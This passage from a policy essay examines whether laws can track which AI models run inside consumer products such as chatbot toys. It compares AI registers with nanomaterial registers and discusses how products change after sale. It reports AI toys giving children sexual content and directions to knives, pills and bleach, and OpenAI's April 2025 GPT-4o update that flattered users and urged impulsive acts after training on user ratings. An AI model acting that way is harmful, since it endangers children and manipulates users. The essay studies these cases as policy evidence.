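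The notice may also come after the sale. A parent can buy a talking doll and find out that it contains AI only when the child switches it on. EU consumer law might fill this gap, because it requires traders to describe a product's main characteristics before the customer commits to buying. The Commission says that AI may count as such a characteristic in services such as companion apps or virtual coaching, even when the AI is obvious. The same directive covers goods, but the Commission's examples are all services, so it is uncertain whether the doll's box has to mention AI.

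The company whose name is on the product is responsible. *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the Act covers manufacturers that sell an AI system together with their product. The developer of the general-purpose model inside the doll has no duty under Article 50 for the model as such. The Commission only encourages developers to add features that would help manufacturers comply.

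### Marks and labels on AI-made content

Providers of systems that generate pictures, sound, video or text must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes. Private individuals have no labelling duty, but the provider must still mark the output of the systems they use. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

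*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, an essay by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford on whether the main proposals for regulating AI are feasible, notes that experts heavily dispute whether hidden watermarks can work reliably for AI-written text. Even a perfect watermark would only show how someone made a picture, so the buyer of a phone would still not know which AI models run on it.

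The Act also requires deployers of emotion recognition systems to give notice, but a family using a toy at home is not a deployer. Nobody has to tell the child that the toy is reading their emotions unless the manufacturer counts as the deployer, for instance because it runs the recognition on its own servers for its own purposes.

### Products that companies need not register

The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, marking exams or recognising emotions. A system is also high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as a toy or a lift, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU product law. Article 49 requires registration only for the Annex III systems, according to SpringLex's *Article 49 Registration*, an online copy of the text. Systems that manage critical infrastructure go into national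 registers instead.

The drafters deliberately left out products. Recital 131, part of the explanatory text reproduced beside the article by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, describes the duty as covering high-risk systems "other than those related to products" under existing EU product law. Those products already undergo safety assessments, but these don't give the public a searchable list of the AI in the products.

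*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the EU's AI Act in July, further narrowed the Act's coverage of products. It exempted machinery from most of the Act and left the Commission to add AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028. It also specified that AI used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

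| Product | Notice at first use? | Entry in the EU database? |
|---|---|---|
| Washing machine with AI that picks the cycle | No, the Commission treats it as obvious | No |
| Television that recommends programmes | No, recommending does not count as interaction | No |
| Robot mower with AI that stops the blades near people | Probably not, since it is plainly a machine | No |
| Doll with a chatbot | Yes | No, unless its purpose is in Annex III |
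| Toy that recognises a child's emotions and responds | Yes | Unclear |

The last row is unclear because the toy belongs to both groups. Article 49 on its own suggests that the company must register the toy, since emotion recognition is in Annex III, but the recital suggests that it need not. The amended Act addresses this overlap only to settle which safety assessment applies. A court would normally give the article more weight than the recital.

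Companies also classify their own systems. A company that concludes its Annex III system poses no significant risk must still register it. The Commission had proposed dropping this requirement. Industry largely welcomed the idea, but civil society groups and some legislators saw a loophole, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. The Parliament and the Council restored the duty, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. They also shortened the form, which no longer asks for a summary of the company's reasons or the countries where it sells the system. Authorities can still request the full assessment.

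A toy company does not have to register its decision that its AI is a convenience feature. ANSES found the same weakness in the French nanomaterials register.

*Article 71* of the Act requires the Commission to set up the database with the member states, but it will not be ready until the second half of 2027, according to Henning's (2026) Euractiv report, *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*. The 2026 amendments postponed the main high-risk rules to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for products, but did not change the article on registration. Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems* therefore lists the duty to register as formally applicable since 2 August 2026. In practice, the duty can hardly bind anyone before December 2027, because the EU also postponed the article that defines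 which systems are high-risk.

### What counts as an AI system

All these duties apply only to an "AI system", which the Act defines as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. Because the system must infer, a thermostat that learns from weeks of use when people come home is AI, but one that follows a rule a person wrote, such as switching on the heating below 19 degrees, is not.

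A thermostat with several hundred hand-written rules about weather, energy prices and the time of day is harder to classify. The European Commission excludes rule-based automatic replies from the definition. But the list of AI types that the European Union published in July, for accrediting the bodies that assess them, includes expert systems, which often consist of hand-written rules. The manufacturer could defend either classification.

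The nanomaterial definitions were also contentious, but they included a particle size that a laboratory could measure, whereas no instrument measures how much a program infers. In separate guidelines from 2025, the Commission gave examples of what the AI definition excludes, such as basic data processing and simple forecasts based on past averages, but companies must still judge the cases that the examples don't settle.

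How legislators define AI also determines how useful a disclosure is. A broad definition would cover cameras that sharpen pictures and phones that predict the next word, so nearly every electronic product would carry the same notice. A narrow one would give manufacturers a reason to describe their software as ordinary automation. New York City legislators tried to avoid the problem by regulating tools according to what employers use them for, but this left employers to decide whether their own use was covered.

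### South Korea and the American states

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, comes closer to a product disclosure law than Article 50 does. Companies must tell users in advance if a product or service uses generative AI or "high-impact" AI, a category that covers uses such as medical devices, loan decisions and transport. They must also label generative output. Companies may give the notice on the product, in the manual or in the terms of service, so a buyer may have to read the small print to find it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would wait at least a year before imposing any.

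American states' AI disclosure laws mostly cover chatbots that people might take for humans. California has banned the use of undisclosed bots to sell goods or influence votes since 2019. Utah requires companies to disclose that they use generative AI when a customer clearly asks, and Maine requires a notice where a chatbot could mislead a reasonable consumer. New York requires companies that run AI companions to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person.

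California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is the most relevant to products because of its exception for smart speakers that take voice commands and don't build a continuing relationship with the user. A chatbot doll would probably not qualify for the exception, because manufacturers design such dolls to be friends.

Colorado legislators passed a broader act in 2024, with a general duty to tell consumers when they are interacting with AI, but postponed its effective date the following year. None of these state laws creates a register of products, so officials in New York and California have no list of AI products, though buyers there may learn that a product is AI while using it.

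### Medical devices and government algorithms

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the best-known list of products that contain AI. The public list passed 1,200 medical devices in 2025 and names each device and its manufacturer. FDA staff compile it mainly by looking for AI-related terms in the summaries of devices the agency has already authorised. The FDA does not ask manufacturers to fill in an "AI" field, and it warns that the list is not comprehensive.

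The FDA's method resembles the Wilson Center's inventory of nano products but has one large advantage: every device on the FDA's list has been through an FDA review, so each entry is a real product with a legal file. But a device can be missing if its summary does not mention AI. The list also gives little information about quality. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan et al., 2024) examined the summaries of 692 devices and found that only 3.6 per cent reported the race or ethnicity of the patients in the tests. Fewer than half gave detailed results of their performance studies.

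The British and Dutch governments have tried to list the algorithms their own departments use. Britain made its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard compulsory for central departments in February 2024. By January 2025 departments had published 33 records, which the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee criticised as too few. In a 2023 National Audit Office survey, about a third of 87 government bodies were using AI, many with more than one tool. Some of those tools were outside the scope of the standard, so the shortfall is hard to measure.

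The Dutch figures are clearer because the Netherlands Court of Audit counted AI systems separately from the national algorithm register. For its 2024 report *Focus on AI in central government*, it asked 70 central government organisations about their AI, and they named 433 systems. Only 5 per cent of these, about 22, were in the register, which was voluntary. Some of the 433 were experiments that a department might reasonably not list yet.

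These bodies had no trade secrets to protect from competitors and answered to the governments that ran the registers, so companies would probably do no better without penalties. The Dutch case also shows why an outside count is useful. The register had several hundred entries and could have looked successful until auditors asked the departments what they were using.

### New York City's hiring law

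New York City has the longest record of requiring private companies to publish information about AI. Since July 2023, under Local Law 144, employers may use an automated tool in hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. They must post a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines start at $500.

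In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as job applicants would. The students found audit reports for 18 employers (4.6 per cent) and notices about the tools for 13 (3.3 per cent).

An employer without a tool covered by the law has nothing to post, so these figures are not compliance rates, as Wright and colleagues explain. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. An employer that lets a manager weigh the software's score against other factors can decide that its tool doesn't count. If one employer in ten had a covered tool, 4.6 per cent would mean that nearly half of those employers complied, but if half had one, it would mean that fewer than one in ten did. Neither the students nor an applicant could distinguish between these cases.

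British officials could not tell why some nanomaterial producers stayed out of the reporting scheme. Making disclosure compulsory, as New York did, does not remove this uncertainty when each company decides for itself whether the law applies.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection was supposed to enforce the law. The New York State Comptroller reported in a December 2025 audit that the department had received only two complaints in two years. Applicants who do not know that software screened them have no reason to complain. Operators at the city's helpline did not correctly route three-quarters of the auditors' test calls.

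The department had also reviewed 32 companies and found one that seemed to be breaking the law. The auditors checked the same companies and identified at least 17 potential violations. This is stronger evidence that the law was failing than the student study, because two sets of officials examined the same companies. But the violations were not proven, and the 32 companies were not a random sample of the city's employers.

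### What developers disclose voluntarily

The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies that develop large AI models on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company discloses where it got its training data. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in the December 2025 edition. In that edition, IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

The fall from 58 to 40 probably overstates how much more secretive companies became. Between the two editions, the researchers made the questions more demanding and changed the set of companies. In 2024 they relied on reports the companies prepared, but in 2025 they had to gather the information themselves for companies that did not cooperate. The gap between IBM and the lowest scorers is better evidence, because every company faced the same questions in the same year. It suggests that most companies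 could disclose more than they choose to.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, their computing power, and how people used their models after release. The last of these matters most for products, because a developer's list of the businesses that pay for access to its model is the nearest thing to an inventory of products that contain it. Few developers publish such a list or anything similar.

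The 2025 edition of the AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, covers 30 agents, which are AI systems that can carry out tasks such as browsing the web or booking travel. Researchers tried to fill in 45 fields for each agent from public sources and asked the developers for corrections. They found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 agents, and no information about testing by outsiders for 23.

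Most of the agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so it was often possible to identify the underlying model. But these were 30 prominent agents, whose developers often advertise the model they use. A toy manufacturer has less reason to name its supplier. The index also can't show whether an agent with no published tests is untested, just as a grey dot in the Danish database did not mean that a nano product was safe.

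### Proposals to register models

Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly (2023), in *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, argued that only the companies building the models knew what they were building and how they tested it. They proposed requiring developers of the largest models to report each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities confidentially to a government office. Offering or using an unregistered model would be illegal. Businesses that buy access could ask the developer for evidence of registration, so customers would help enforce the rule.

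They compared this with the registration of corporations, securities dealers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. Unlike the public database in the draft EU AI Act, their register would be confidential, which they thought would protect innovation. It would impose no safety requirements at first. They expected nearly all those who complied to be harmless, and thought a company that avoided such a simple duty would draw attention to itself.

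*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) sets out a more detailed version. Hadfield is a co-author, and Cuéllar and O'Reilly collaborated on the report, so it is not independent support for the idea. Developers would register a model before release and confirm or update the entry twice a year. They would report the computing power used in training, the results of safety tests, the model's functions and how they monitor it after release. Companies that failed to register would pay a share of their annual turnover. To limit paperwork, developers could group models into families and keep full information only on the most capable ones.

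Guha and colleagues doubted that such schemes would work as intended, although one of them, Cuéllar, is among the best-known supporters of a register. They argued that registration criteria may not track risk. Their introduction gives the example of biological and chemical weapons, where smaller programs that are not language models can also propose new toxic compounds. They expected problems with "volume, evasion, and inter-agency coordination", and thought that registration might give governments more information while undermining independent evaluation.

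Disclosure rules for nanomaterials and AI face similar objections. Some of the information may be impossible to collect, and an agency needs technical staff to know what to ask for and check the answers. The French nanomaterials register had both problems with particle measurements, but it did better with names and weights, which companies already had. The list that McKernon and colleagues propose for AI includes easy items, such as the developer's name, and hard ones, such as the provenance of training data.

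The objection about risk is stronger for consumer products. Hadfield and colleagues wanted the threshold set slightly above the abilities of GPT-4, the leading model of early 2023. By 2026 many models had passed that level, so a fixed threshold would cover far more developers than they had in mind. A rising threshold would keep exempting older models that companies still build into products. A small model that listens for a child's voice in a toy would not have met the threshold in any year.

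Guha and colleagues preferred narrower measures that address missing information about new risks, such as compulsory reporting of adverse events. Such reporting would help with toys, but if parents in three countries reported that different dolls gave their children dangerous advice, officials would still have to find out whether the dolls share a model.

### Why a list of models is not a list of products

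Suppose a government had a complete model register and learned that one of the models gave children dangerous advice. It could find the developer in minutes. The developer could list its direct customers, but one might be a cloud company that resells access to thousands of businesses, and another might sell a speech service to toy manufacturers. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, it would not know who was using it. Neither the proposed registers nor the EU's database would show which products use the model, since McKernon and colleagues would have users check that a model is registered but not report which products they put it in.

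The French register traces nanoparticles by giving each supplier a declaration number, which its customers cite in their own filings. In a similar register for AI, a developer might register its model and pass the number to a speech company, which would cite it in its own filing and pass a new number to ten toy manufacturers, each selling five toys. With one filing from each company, 12 in all, officials could trace a fault in the model to all ten manufacturers. They would still not know which toys were affected if the register followed the French rules, which don't require companies to name finished products. If each manufacturer added the names of its toys to its filing, the same 12 filings would identify all 50 toys.

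This should need far fewer filings than the nanomaterial use register whose cost the Commission estimated, because a toy is usually the last product in a model's supply chain, whereas a pigment goes on into paints and furniture. The numbers would also protect trade secrets, since the speech company would not have to tell its customers which model it uses.

Under the 2026 amendments to EU law, a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give. Adding a number to that agreement would take almost no extra work. But the requirement does not cover ordinary toys and appliances, and the companies keep the agreements private unless an authority asks for them.

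The numbers would work best where one company sells another access to a model. They would work less well for models that anyone can download, because no seller supplies a number. The manufacturer could look up the model in a public register, or officials could identify it by a hash, a short code calculated from the model's file. But retraining the model on a few thousand conversations with children, or compressing it to fit a cheap chip, changes the file and therefore the hash. Officials would then have to rely on the manufacturer to say which model the toy's version came from.

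Some products use several models and send each question to whichever is cheapest or best suited, so a filing might have to list five numbers. Small models would need numbers too, so the register would have to abandon the high threshold that keeps it manageable. Errors in a supplier's filing would also carry over to filings that cite its number, as they do in France.

Inspectors would have trouble catching a false number. The FDA's system of unique device identifiers, which McKernon and colleagues cite as a precedent, records the model and version of each medical device so that officials can follow it through its life. It works partly because the manufacturer has to keep records of changes to the object that carries the identifier. A doll that relies on a remote server can switch to another AI model overnight with no visible change, and the number on file would then refer to a model the doll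 no longer uses.

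## AI products that change after sale

In November 2025, Kumma, a talking teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy, lost access to the AI model it normally ran on. Less than two weeks later it was back on sale at the same $99 price, running newer models. A register entry that named the model in October would have been out of date by December, and nobody could have seen the change by looking at the bear.

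### A new model in the same bear

The US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, bought four toys with chatbots in 2025 and talked to them. *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reported that the toys' safety filters varied in quality and sometimes broke down completely. According to *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* (Combs, 2025), one of the toys, Kumma, explained how to light a match and, in conversations of more than ten minutes, talked about sex in explicit detail.

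FoloToy's teddy bear ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but owners could choose another model on a website. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* notes that the bear's tips on where to find knives and pills came from tests with a model from the French developer Mistral. OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025). That suspension could not prevent the answers the bear gave through Mistral's model.

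FoloToy stopped selling its AI toys, reviewed them for a week and then resumed sales. eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare* reports that the price had not changed. The owners' website now offered two versions of GPT-5.1. Landymore could not find out which model FoloToy's teddy bear used by default, and neither FoloToy nor OpenAI would say whether OpenAI had officially restored access. Landymore's *Bear Market* quotes R.J. Cross, one of the testers, who thought a week seemed short but said it mattered more whether the toys now behaved better.

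Kumma behaved better when PIRG tested seven toys in 2026. The bear cut off inappropriate conversations even in longer chats, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). But Pendley's *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (2026) reports that the testers found it harder than before to tell which model the bear used. Before the scandal, FoloToy had advertised GPT-4o by name, according to Engadget's *FoloToy's AI teddy bear is back on sale following its brief foray*. IOGEAR's keyboards similarly became harder to identify once the company stopped mentioning nanosilver.

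PIRG's testers were adults who deliberately tested the toys' limits, and Engadget notes that the group thought young children were unlikely to use a word like "kink". The tests therefore show what the toys could say but not how often children heard it.

### Changes with and without a new model

OpenAI has published an unusually detailed account of a model update that went wrong. On 24 and 25 April 2025 it gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that was sycophantic. It flattered users, told them what they wanted to hear, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model pursues human approval above all else.

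OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the cause. In one stage of training, developers score a model's answers and adjust the model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones. OpenAI had added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and several other changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score, which had limited flattery.

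The new version of GPT‑4o did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update. It did not announce the update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. By Sunday 27 April it knew that they were not, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The faulty version was therefore in use for four or five days, in a service with 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

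This is OpenAI's account of its own mistake, and it does not measure the harm. But the company had little to gain from admitting that it had overruled its testers, so the sequence of events it describes is probably accurate.

Late on the Sunday, OpenAI made its first repair by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, without changing the model itself. This reduced much of the flattery overnight. A register that recorded only model versions would have shown no change until Monday. Connecting a model to a new tool can also alter a product without changing the model. For example, a doll that gains web search can repeat things its model never learned in training.

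A product can also change through use. ChatGPT can remember facts about its users, and OpenAI had seen cases in which this memory made the flattery worse, although it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Many AI toys also remember things about the child, so two identical dolls can behave differently after a month in different homes. Filters can even become less reliable during a single long conversation, as happened in PIRG's 2026 tests of a panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo.

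Sometimes a product has not changed, and people only discover later what it could always do. Testers would have missed much of what they found in Kumma if they had stopped talking to it after five minutes. Alilo's bunny gave PIRG sexually explicit answers in 2025, and the company promised a rigorous review. In 2026 the bunny gave such answers again, along with directions for finding bleach and plastic bags. An outsider cannot tell whether Alilo's repair never worked or a later update undid it.

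Possible hazards of nanomaterials have also been discovered late. Sweet manufacturers had used titanium dioxide for decades before toxicologists raised the possibility that it damages DNA. An accurate register entry is useful in such cases because the listed products still contain the substance or model when someone discovers the hazard.

### Silver that washes out

Products containing nanomaterials can also change after sale, so the contrast with AI products is easy to overstate. *The Behavior of Silver Nanotextiles during Washing* (Geranio, Heuberger and Nowack, 2009) reports how much silver nine treated fabrics released when washed. In one wash the fabrics lost from less than 1 per cent to 45 per cent of their silver, depending on how the manufacturer had attached it. At least half of the released silver, and usually more than three-quarters, was in pieces larger than 450 nanometres, too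 coarse to count as nano.

If every wash removed the same share of silver, which the researchers did not show, the leakiest fabric would keep 17 per cent after three washes and a fabric that lost 1 per cent each time would keep 97 per cent. The word "nanosilver" on the packaging would then describe the second fabric well for years, but the first poorly within a month.

Particles also change before they reach anyone, as the PTFE fumes did when they aged and clumped. Manufacturers change recipes too. A sunscreen brand that switches pigment suppliers may get particles of a different size under the same ingredient name.

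The important differences are who makes the change and which products it reaches. A new sunscreen formula affects only new tubes, which reach shops as old stock runs out. An AI update can reach products that people bought years ago, and OpenAI's reached ChatGPT's users in two days. FoloToy said it had deployed its new safety rules through its cloud system, so they presumably also reached bears it had already sold.

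Nobody can put silver back into a sock, but a company can remotely reverse a change to an AI product. OpenAI restored the earlier version of GPT-4o in about a day. The same remote control lets a company repair or damage all its AI toys overnight, and families may not notice either change.

User behavior also affects AI products much more than nanomaterial products. Washing conditions matter for silver, and bleach made it dissolve much faster, but a laboratory can test the common detergents and temperatures. Nobody can list everything a four-year-old might say to a doll. Pendley points out that children ask the same question again and again, phrasing it a little differently each time.

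These differences are a reason to be careful with historical comparisons. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the American research organisation RAND, compared generative AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Vermeer concluded that "AI is like all these examples, and none of them", and that which lessons apply depends on the kind of AI. One of the clearest lessons was that governments can control physical things much more easily than software and knowledge. They could monitor uranium and missile tests, but American export controls failed to stop the spread of encryption software.

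Vermeer did not discuss nanomaterials, but powders are physical, whereas AI models are digital files. By this reasoning, France's success in tracing tonnages is weaker evidence about AI than a similar success with software would be.

There are two replies to this. Vermeer was mostly concerned with stopping dangerous technology from spreading, whereas a register only has to record where it has gone, which it can do without preventing anyone from copying a file. Vermeer also thought that governments could probably always find some physical item that gave them some control. Officials can start with a talking doll's importer, its box or the shop that sells it, but they have less to go on with an app.

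### How long an entry stays true

Suppose a manufacturer files a correct description of its toy once a year, as French companies do for nanomaterials, and the toy changes at random moments, on average *λ* times a year. The chance that the toy has not changed *t* years after the filing is e^(−*λt*). Averaging this over the year gives the expected share of the year for which the entry is correct, (1 − e^(−*λ*))/*λ*.

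If the manufacturer must report each change within 15 days and always takes the full 15, the entry is correct whenever the toy has not changed in the past 15 days, which is e^(−15*λ*/365) of the time.

| Changes a year | Entry correct with annual filing | Entry correct with filing 15 days after each change |
|---|---|---|
| One every two years | 79% | 98% |
| 1 | 63% | 96% |
| 4 | 25% | 85% |
| 5 | 20% | 81% |
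| 12 | 8% | 61% |

The update rates are assumptions, and only the fourth row has even a rough guide. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, excluding any smaller ones. Toy manufacturers may update less often, but no public source seems to give their rates.

Annual filings would be correct for less of the year if products changed at regular intervals, because random timing leaves some long gaps without a change. If four changes came exactly three months apart, an entry filed on a random date would be correct for only 12.5 per cent of the year on average. A slow timetable like the French one reduces accuracy further. If a toy manufacturer described its product as it stood on 31 December, filed the description four months later and left it there for a year, the entry would be correct for about 6 per cent of that year, assuming four random changes a year.

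The 15-day rule in the table assumes that each filing covers only one change. The manufacturer could instead describe the product as it stands on the day of filing, including any later changes. With four changes a year, that would raise the figure from 85 to 86 per cent. But a version that lasted only a few days, like the April GPT-4o, might never appear on the record.

If each update to a toy's entry cost what the European Commission's consultants assumed for updating a nanomaterial notification, four updates a year would cost about €210 per toy. Repetition is a larger problem. If a developer updated a model used in 10,000 different toys, manufacturers would have to file 10,000 forms about the same change. The developer could avoid this by filing once, if manufacturers cited that filing's number in their own entries.

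### Rules for updates

The United States has the most developed rules for products that change after sale, but only for medical devices. A manufacturer normally has to go back to the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has also let it submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer expects to make, how it will test each one, the criteria for passing, and the risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without asking again if they pass the tests.

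For example, a company whose software looks for signs of stroke in brain scans could get permission in advance to retrain it on images from other makes of scanner. The permission would not cover using the software to find tumours.

Plans like this also keep disclosures accurate for longer if the public file describes the planned changes, because those changes then do not make it wrong. If three of a product's four yearly changes fall within the plan, only one makes the file inaccurate, and an annual filing would be correct for 63 per cent of the year instead of 25 per cent.

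The method works only if the manufacturer tests for the right faults. OpenAI's April update passed its tests because none of them measured sycophancy, so a plan built on those tests would have allowed it. A stroke detector does one task, and doctors can check its results against the patient's diagnosis. Listing in advance everything that could go wrong is much harder for a doll that talks about anything.

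The EU's AI Act similarly requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change after sale that the provider did not plan for in the original safety assessment and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the start do not count, even if the system keeps learning. Any other company that substantially modifies the system takes over the provider's duties.

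Providers must also monitor their high-risk systems after sale and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning of them. An update that made a system more flattering, for example, would not trigger a report under this rule unless it led to serious harm.

This applies only to high-risk systems, whose main rules the EU has postponed, and most chatbot dolls will probably fall outside it. The provider also makes the first judgement about whether a change is substantial, and it can be badly wrong in good faith. In April 2025, OpenAI expected an update to be subtle but had to withdraw it within days. If companies only had to report changes they considered important, that version might never have been recorded.

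Liability law covers ordinary toys as well. The EU's new product liability directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. Under the 1985 directive it replaces, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. Under the new one, the manufacturer remains liable for later defects that come from something under its control, such as an update or a failure to supply a safety update. Courts must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. The developer of a model can be liable too if a manufacturer has built the model into a defective product.

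A claimant still has to prove damage, which the directive limits mainly to death, injury, lost data and damaged property. Injury includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised, so parents whose child heard something obscene would often have no claim. They might also struggle to prove which version of the software was running at the time. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court will presume the product was defective. A dated record of versions would shorten any dispute over which one was running.

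Pendley, a trial lawyer who works on children's safety online, wants rules for AI in toys to be closer to those for physical materials. A toy manufacturer that changed its stuffing would have to consider whether the new material was safe. Pendley thinks it should also arrange a new evaluation if it switches AI providers, adds conversational abilities or alters its filters. The manufacturer would pay, and independent testers would examine significant changes. Lawyers who bring child safety cases would benefit from the records this creates, but the comparison with stuffing is fair.

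Requiring companies to retest updates before release can delay repairs. If OpenAI had needed an outside evaluation before replacing the April version, many more people would have used that version in the meantime. A retesting rule would therefore need an exception for urgent repairs, and a return to an earlier, tested version is the easiest case to exempt. Companies might describe ordinary updates as urgent, but an inspector with a record of the versions could check whether they were.

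### Whether change defeats a register

One argument, based on the figures in the table, is that an entry describing how a toy behaves, which topics it refuses or how it scored in a safety test could be wrong for most of the year. A wrong entry can do more harm than no entry, because parents who look up a good test result from June might trust the toy in December, when it runs a different model. An entry based on PIRG's 2025 findings would have made Kumma look worse than it was by the following year.

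Recording which model a product uses solves only part of the problem. Kumma's owners could choose between models, so two bears from the same shipment might run on models from different companies. A model can also change without the manufacturer noticing, in which case the manufacturer may not report it. Developers usually sell access to dated versions that stay fixed until the developer withdraws them, but they also offer names that always point to the latest version. A toy company that uses one of these names gets a new model whenever the developer decides.

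However, a toy's model probably changes less often than its behaviour, which shifts with every new instruction and filter. If a manufacturer changes models once every two years, an annual entry naming the model would be correct 79 per cent of the time, whereas an annual description of behaviour that changes monthly would be correct only 8 per cent of the time. Kumma's manufacturer changed models faster, but a scandal forced it to.

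Up-to-date entries also matter less for tracing a fault than for advising a shopper. Officials investigating a harmful conversation from March need to know what the toy was running then, and they can learn this from an entry that arrived two weeks late, so a complete history is more useful to them than a current description.

Annual filing also misses versions, because it records only those still running on the filing day. With four random changes a year, about three-quarters of versions would go unrecorded, since the share recorded follows the same formula as the share of time an entry is correct. The April GPT-4o, which lasted about four days, would have had roughly a 1 per cent chance of running on the filing day. Filing after each change records every version, provided that companies report changes they have already reversed.

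Sceptics can reply that developers keep such histories anyway. OpenAI identified the faulty version, withdrew it and published an explanation without a government register. It could also cut off FoloToy as soon as it chose to. A register would add little for a large, attentive developer that serves its own users.

Toys are a harder case. Outside testers, not OpenAI, discovered what Kumma was saying, and OpenAI's records could not have shown what the bear said when it used a Mistral model. A developer also cannot withdraw a model that a manufacturer has downloaded and installed on a chip inside the toy. In these cases only the manufacturer knows which model the product contains, so somebody has to ask the manufacturer.

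A list of affected toys does not show which families own them. On 23 November 2026 more than 155 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of chatbot toys until independent tests showed they were safe, and to warn existing customers and offer refunds. The groups had found more than 50 such toys on Amazon's American site. Pendley argues that online marketplaces can reach many of the buyers because they keep purchase records. With a register that linked AI models to toys, a marketplace could identify which customers to contact.

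A register may be more useful for AI products than for nanomaterials because AI products can be changed after sale. The European Commission saw little benefit in withdrawing nanomaterial products within days, because the harm it feared was mostly chronic. A doll that gives a dangerous answer can cause harm in one evening, and the manufacturer may be able to correct it within a day. The sooner officials know which toys share the faulty model, the more harm they can prevent, but only if the manufacturer still exists and still runs the server.
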